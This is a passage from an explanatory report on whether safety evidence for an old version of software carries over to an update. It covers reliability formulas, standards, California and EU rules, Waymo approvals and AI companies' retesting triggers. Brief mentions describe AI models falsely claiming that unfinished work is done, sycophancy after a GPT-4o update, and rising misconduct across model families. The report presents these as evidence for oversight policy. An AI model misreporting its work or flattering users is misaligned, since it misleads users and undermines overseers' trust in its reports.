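That exchange rate is probably only a rough guide. The Warwick paper uses the simple form of the no-worse claim and leaves out the proof. For the same beliefs, the formula from Salako and colleagues gives about 85% after the 1,000 winter scenarios, so 89.9% looks too high for a guaranteed minimum. The Warwick calculation also stops at 1,000, while under the Salako formula confidence would peak at around 2,200 clean winter scenarios and fall to roughly 75% by 10,000. The stronger claim might be defensible here, since fewer difficult scenarios should help the car however good it is.

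A change of season is also an easy case, because anyone can count rainy days and hours of darkness. Nobody has a comparable measurement of what retraining did to a neural network. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for later work. Even for the weather, the fall from 14% to 9% is a good reason to think summer is safer, but it doesn't determine the number 0.9, which someone still had to choose.

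People also misjudge changes of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues mention the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5. The belief that the new rocket would place no greater demands on the platform was wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

### Where could f come from?

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the no-worse claim, but they suggest some evidence that could support one. Programmers who fix bugs succeed more often than they do harm, so f should be above 50% for a fix, and a cautious assessor could use 50%. In the example above, that assessor would need about 5,100 clean trials of B to reach 99%, more than the 3,560 needed by an assessor who ignored A's history. A higher f needs better evidence, such as an analysis of the design or statistics on how often verification tools miss faults.

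None of this fits retraining well, because reviewers can't trace what changed. A developer could instead count how many earlier updates did harm, but none has published that figure. Even a private count would take a long time to support a high f. With one release every 11 weeks, six years without a harmful update would show only that at least about 90% of updates are harmless, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that 99% are harmless would take more than 60 years. A developer can also tell whether an update was harmless only for common types of failure. To use the same f for deaths, the assessor has to assume that an update that doesn't increase hard braking doesn't increase deaths either.

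Published experiments suggest rather low values of f. Misconduct rose in four of the nine AI model families that Li and colleagues compared, which would make f about 56%. If only the two rises that were too large to be explained by chance count as harm, f is about 78%. Both values are below the 80% that the assessor in the example already had without looking at A.

Part of the problem is that "no worse" is a very strict standard. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.4 claimed that unfinished work was done in 259 of every 100,000 answers, against 256 for GPT-5.2. By that standard the new model was worse, but the difference is too small to matter. If retraining leaves a failure rate almost unchanged, the rate will rise slightly about as often as it falls, so an honest estimate of f is close to 50%. The worst-case calculation then treats every slight rise as if it had pushed B past the limit.

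An assessor might find it much easier to defend a looser claim, such as that B is at most five times worse than A, however good A is. The reasoning behind the formula still seems to work if 5e replaces e, as long as 5e is below p. If the assessor is 98% confident in this looser claim, confidence in the example starts at 98% and reaches 99% after about 1,400 clean trials, instead of 2,660. This approach needs a wide gap between the goal and the limit. Waymo has one for injury crashes, where its rate is less than a fifth of the human benchmark.

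The City group has also studied the chance that a system has no relevant faults. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, after 10,000 trials of B without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate is 1,000 per million trials. If the assessor is also 50% confident that A has no faults, that rate drops to 37 per million, because if A has no faults and B is no worse than A, B has no faults either.

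*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) extends this idea to the old version's operating record. It finds that the record can add substantially to trust in the new version, especially while the new version has little operating experience, but that the benefit has limits. The benefit also depends on the strength of the analysis supporting the claim that the new version is no worse, so an assessor still has to supply f.

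Confidence that software is fault-free is hard to justify by checking it against evidence. Rushby (2014) proposes testing by experiment the theory that following software standards gives measurable confidence of this kind. Rushby says this is difficult because good safety-critical software should not fail in service, so there is no drop in failures to count. It may also be reasonable to assign some chance of perfection to software that only has to shut down a reactor, but few people would do so for a machine-learned driver.

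Aviation has a longer history to draw on. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, recommend studying past cases to learn how far to doubt a safety claim. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an invented example. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new model knowing nothing more about it faces an accident risk of up to about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the safety analysis was wrong.

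The same is true of an update. If f is 90%, most of the risk in the new version comes from the other 10%, and proving that A was even safer doesn't reduce that risk. In his talk, Strigini announces a report on Airworthiness Directives, which are orders to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already in service. The report could help show how often approved designs turn out to be dangerous. That would give assessors an actual count where they now have to guess, although it wouldn't measure the share of driving-software updates that do harm.

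Controlled experiments would be faster than waiting for operating history to accumulate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) proposes that researchers make known changes to a driving system, its sensors or its simulator, and then compare full retesting with retesting only what the change should affect. They would measure how much physical testing the partial retest saves and which important problems it misses. Repeated over many kinds of change, these experiments could give assessors a defensible value of f for failures common enough to appear in a test.

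Another option is to measure the difference between the versions directly. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* warns that reusing regression tests gives a biased estimate of the failure rate, because the changes to the software are related to earlier results on the same tests. It proposes estimating how differently successive versions behave and using the old version as a reference, so that people check fewer results by hand. Whatever the update was meant to do, if A and B behave differently on only one in 10,000 inputs drawn at random from real use, B's failure probability is at most one in 10,000 higher than A's.

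Comparing the old and new versions works best for software with simple outputs, such as a monitor that decides whether to brake. Two chatbots seldom write the same answer, and two planners seldom steer exactly the same path, so someone has to decide which differences matter. To support a claim about deaths, the comparison would also have to cover hundreds of millions of miles without an important difference. Few versions of driving software stay in service long enough to cover that distance on the road, so the comparison would usually have to be done in simulation.

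## What must be shown again under standards, laws and company policies?

Standards and laws seldom require the probability that the City researchers use in their calculations, which is the probability that the update made nothing worse. They usually list the kinds of change for which a developer must produce new evidence. Much then depends on which kinds are listed and on who decides whether a particular update is one of them.

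### Identical, or at least equivalent

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down industrial plants. Under it, operating history can count as "proven in use" evidence for a system, but Salako and colleagues explain that the history must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use. An assessor independent of the developers decides whether the history meets this requirement.

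Robotaxi companies don't have to apply this condition to their driving software. If Waymo did, its record at the end of June 2026 would shrink from 271 million miles to at most about 43 million, because only miles driven by the version then in service would count. Even those miles would count only for the cities and seasons in which that version had driven. Salako and colleagues find this loss of evidence most disturbing for systems with extreme reliability targets, because assessors of such systems rarely have enough evidence of safe operation to begin with.

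French railway law is more lenient. It allows a new or modified system that is at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. A form of the no-worse claim satisfies both tests. Salako and colleagues would attach a probability to such a claim, but a regulator has to accept or reject it.

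### Updates under UL 4600 and the UN rules

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, built around the safety case. When the software changes, the developer has to work out which parts of the safety argument the change affects and renew the evidence for them. Someone independent of the development team assesses the result. The standard sets no minimum mileage for a new version, and old driving data can stay in the safety case if the developer can justify its relevance.

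This works better for a patch to hand-written code than for retraining. After retraining, the developer has to either assume that the change may have affected nearly every part of the argument or rely on tests to show that it didn't.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to road vehicles in the European Union, Japan and many other places, though not in the United States. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses each update itself. If the update affects something the authority approved, such as the braking system, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update.

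Regulation 156 also links each approval to an identification number for the relevant software, so an inspector can check what a car is running. A similar number on every crash report and mileage total would make it much easier to split a pooled record by software version. The regulation gives no credit for miles driven on earlier software.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. A manufacturer must tell the authority about modifications to an approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether the existing approval still covers the modified type. The authority therefore has more say than under Regulation 156, but only if the manufacturer recognises a software change as a modification.

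US federal law requires no comparable approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Any advance permission a robotaxi company needs comes largely from the states.

### California's list of changes

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may serve the public. Its new rules gained approval on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text of the rules, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists seven changes that a company can't put on the road until the DMV has approved them:

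- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

A company must tell the DMV within ten business days if its representative has a new telephone number. The same section doesn't include software releases, such as a new planner, among the changes a company must report.

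The DMV may suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys automated functions that it didn't disclose in its application. An update that adds a function might therefore need disclosure, but replacing the entire perception system to do the same job better probably wouldn't.

A company making a change on the list has to submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles on public roads, half of what it needs for a first permit. For heavy trucks the minimum is 250,000 miles, and up to 200,000 of those may be driven outside California. The rules don't require all the miles to be driven with the same software version.

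Waymo's fleet drives 25,000 miles in a little over an hour, though the miles that count here must come from testing in the intended conditions. That distance is very weak evidence about crashes. A driver with ten times the human rate of injury crashes in Waymo's cities would still have about a 39% chance of finishing 25,000 miles without an injury crash. A test of that length can reveal a car that brakes for shadows or can't find its lane, so it is useful as an initial check. Evidence that the car is safe from serious crashes has to come from the rest of the application.

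The DMV decides on that application and may consult outside experts. It can consider past operation. A first application for a driverless car must include the collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles from the previous 12 months. If a version lasts about 11 weeks, those 12 months cover four or five versions.

However, the DMV sees a description of the safety case, not all the evidence behind it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. It also says that a manufacturer must refine the safety case throughout the system's life, so the DMV expects the argument to change with the software. The DMV relies on regular data reports and requests for information to follow what happens between applications, but it doesn't review each new version of the argument before the cars use the software.

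The DMV can also restrict a permit after something goes wrong, for example by limiting the road types or hours of operation. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV decides whether that is enough. In that case a new release does need evidence, and a clean record from before the incident probably won't help much.

### How Waymo's new vehicle won approval

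Waymo needed the state's permission for its sixth-generation vehicle, the Ojai, because it is a new model. The DMV approved the Ojai on 21 November 2025, under the earlier rules, and also allowed Waymo to serve much more of California. Waymo then had to go to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry paying passengers in the Ojai.

The CPUC's requirement applies when a change in operations would materially affect the company's Passenger Safety Plan, which describes how it protects riders. In its application, *Advice Letter 0004* (28 January 2026), Waymo wrote that it was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week in four states and had completed more than 10 million in California. It also cited its published comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers.

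The letter credits all of this to Waymo's service or to "the Waymo Driver", the company's name for its automated driving system. It doesn't divide the trips by vehicle or software version. Nearly all the trips must have been in the older Jaguars, since Waymo launched the sixth generation only in February. The crash comparison also covers only surface streets, but the operating conditions Waymo listed for both vehicles include freeways.

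Waymo wrote in its letter to the commission that its technology had proved "highly transferable to new environments" and that the company validates the system before driving without a human in any new area. Waymo did not claim that the Jaguars' record proved the Ojai safe, but it also did not report how the Ojai itself had performed.

San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee protested the request, and Waymo replied. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists the request as suspended until 27 June for further staff review. In May, Waymo added information on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and looks after riders during disruptions. CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026) records the request's approval on 14 August, 198 days after the original letter.

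Examining the Ojai's crash risk is mainly the DMV's job, so it would be unfair to fault the CPUC for not doing it. But the case shows how easily a company can cite its whole record in an application for a new vehicle without anyone having to say how much of that record applies. If versions last about 11 weeks, the driving software also changed two or three times while the request was pending, and none of those changes was a reason to restart the process.

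### "Similarly safe" models in the European Union

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, contains something close to a no-worse claim. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

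The chapter covers what the AI Act calls systemic risks and names four that every developer has to consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. Before releasing a model, the developer assesses these risks and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models.

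A developer can do less if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The comparison has three conditions, applied separately to each risk. First, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must not know of any difference, such as in the model's tendencies, tools or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

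A model that meets the conditions spares its developer several duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated Model Report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Required, with a few exceptions | Not required if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
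| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The developer makes the comparison itself but has to justify it in the Model Report, so the AI Office can object. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty, but the developer doesn't have to state how confident it is, which is the number f in the City researchers' formulas.

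High scores count against a model here because the benchmarks measure abilities people could misuse. A new flagship model is usually more capable than the last one, so it will often fail the test. The provision is more useful for a smaller model released alongside a large one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains its Opus and Sonnet models together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. The speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

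The Code has a sensible protection against small changes that add up. If each of ten updates made a model 3% more dangerous, no single comparison with the previous version would look alarming, but the tenth version would be 34% more dangerous than the original. A reference model released since the Code came out must have completed the full assessment. A model accepted as similarly safe skips part of that assessment, so it can't be the reference for the next update. The developer therefore apparently has to compare the tenth version with the original rather than the ninth.

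If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessment it skipped. Companies have been replacing chatbot models so quickly that the model that relied on the reference might no longer be the default by then.

### When a Model Report has to change

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a new use of the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the changed model. Otherwise, it must finish them within a reasonable time.

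These triggers can cover changes that don't alter a model's name or weights, such as letting a chatbot run code. But the change has to be material, and the developer judges that first. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was further post-training, but no release test measured sycophancy, so under a rule like this one the company might well have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

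The Code requires developers to monitor their models in use and take account of incidents with similar models, so a bad record on the old model can force a new assessment of the new one. Even a long record of harmless use generally doesn't exempt the new model from assessment. The main exception is that models released before the Code can serve as references without the full assessment, as long as nothing else suggests that their risks are unacceptable.

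This asymmetry is reasonable for these risks, because ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to help with a biological weapon. Old records are a better guide to everyday failures, but the Code isn't mainly about those.

### What the companies require of themselves

Leading developers also have their own policies on when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the policies then in force in November 2025. The versions it listed for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had these triggers:

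| Policy | Date | What called for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 2025 | A fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | A new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a change in how people can use the model that made the earlier findings inapplicable |
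| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic's six-month limit, like the fixed reference model in the EU Code, is meant to ensure that a series of small improvements leads to a test, even if none of them would have triggered one alone. The other two policies depend more on someone noticing that a particular update is significant.

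Each company's own staff decide whether an update meets the trigger. At Anthropic, this is the job of a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A company can also rewrite its triggers. Anthropic did so in February 2026 with the third version of its policy, which is based on risk reports every few months and a fresh comparison when a new model is significantly more capable.

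The triggers in the table depend on what a model can do, and past use without incident doesn't postpone them. They would miss many of the changes in the replay study. For example, a new model that lies about its tools three times as often, but is no better at chemistry or hacking, might not trigger any of them. Companies do check for such faults in ordinary release testing, but outsiders have no fixed rule to hold them to there.

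### Would stricter triggers delay repairs?

If every driving release needed the DMV's approval, the department would have 30 business days to say whether an application was complete and another 30 to list its deficiencies. Those 12 weeks are slightly longer than a version may last. Waymo released its fix for the school-bus fault on 5 November 2025. A full 12-week review would have delayed the fix until 28 January 2026, and cars with the known fault would have kept encountering school buses until then unless Waymo had taken them off the road.

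Testing AI models also takes time. The EU Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most risks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1. Evaluators could start before a model is finished, but requiring the full process for every small repair would delay many repairs by about a month.

Delaying an update for review could lead to more crashes than the review prevents. Suppose an update would prevent one in ten of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. The fleet has about 2.6 of these crashes a week, so a 12-week delay would lead to about three that the update would have prevented. Now suppose that one update in 20 doubles the crash rate, and that reviewers would catch every such update, which would otherwise stay in service for 11 weeks. Each bad update would cause about 29 extra crashes, so review would prevent an average of about 1.4 crashes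 per update. In this rough calculation with invented figures, review does more harm than good unless more than about one update in nine doubles the crash rate.

The result depends on the update improving safety. Delaying an update that only lets riders change the music makes nobody less safe. The result also depends on the kind of harm. Advance review is less valuable for injury crashes than for rare disasters, because monitoring would soon reveal a doubling in injury crashes.

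California requires software updates because old software can be dangerous. Companies must certify that they will provide updates at least once a year, or as necessary to improve safety. A manufacturer must not let a privately owned car drive itself until the car has installed the available updates that the manufacturer has validated. A rule that slowed every update would work against these requirements.

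Some of the delay is avoidable. Restoring an earlier version shouldn't need new approval if regulators have already accepted it. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o took about a day, and nobody would have gained from a longer wait. A company could also release an emergency repair at once, as long as it submits the evidence afterwards. For the school-bus repair, an outside reviewer could then have asked how many buses the repaired cars had met and how often they had failed.

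### Who decides that a change is minor?

Under UN Regulation 156, the CPUC's rule, the EU Code and the companies' policies, the developer is the first to decide whether a change matters. This is reasonable because nobody else knows the system as well. But a developer that judges a change to be minor is predicting its effect, and it then skips the tests that might have proved the prediction wrong.

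The developer also saves time and money by calling a change minor, and this can affect even an honest developer's judgement. An outsider with nothing to gain from releasing the GPT-4o update that week might have given more weight to the uneasy testers, though the favourable results could just as easily have impressed an outsider.

Handing the judgement to a regulator helps only if its staff are able to make it. The chairs of the EU drafting group supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that the office would need unusually skilled recruits. An agency that can't keep up may approve whatever it receives, in which case updates would be delayed but get little scrutiny.

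California's triggers require little judgement. Anyone can check whether a car is a new model or drives in a new county, so a company can't easily argue that such a change is minor. But the list omits the software changes that worry Koopman and others, which outsiders can't see. A trigger such as "any material change in behaviour" would include them, but only the developer could tell at the time whether a change met it. Much of the disagreement about strict triggers arises because it is hard to write a rule that covers the important changes and that outsiders can also check.

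Regulators could require notice of every change but approval of only a few. A company would file each version's number, release date and purpose, along with its reasons for calling a change minor. Filing this notice would not delay the release, and after an accident a regulator could compare the company's reasons with what happened. Over several years, the regulator could also use the filings to see how often changes that a company called minor had done harm.

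American medical device law lets a manufacturer agree with the FDA in advance on the changes it plans to make, how it will test each one and what result the device must achieve. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new clearance. Any dispute over which changes are minor therefore happens before the company has a finished update it wants to release. This approach suits planned changes, such as retraining on more data of the same kind, but the agreed tests could still miss an unexpected fault.
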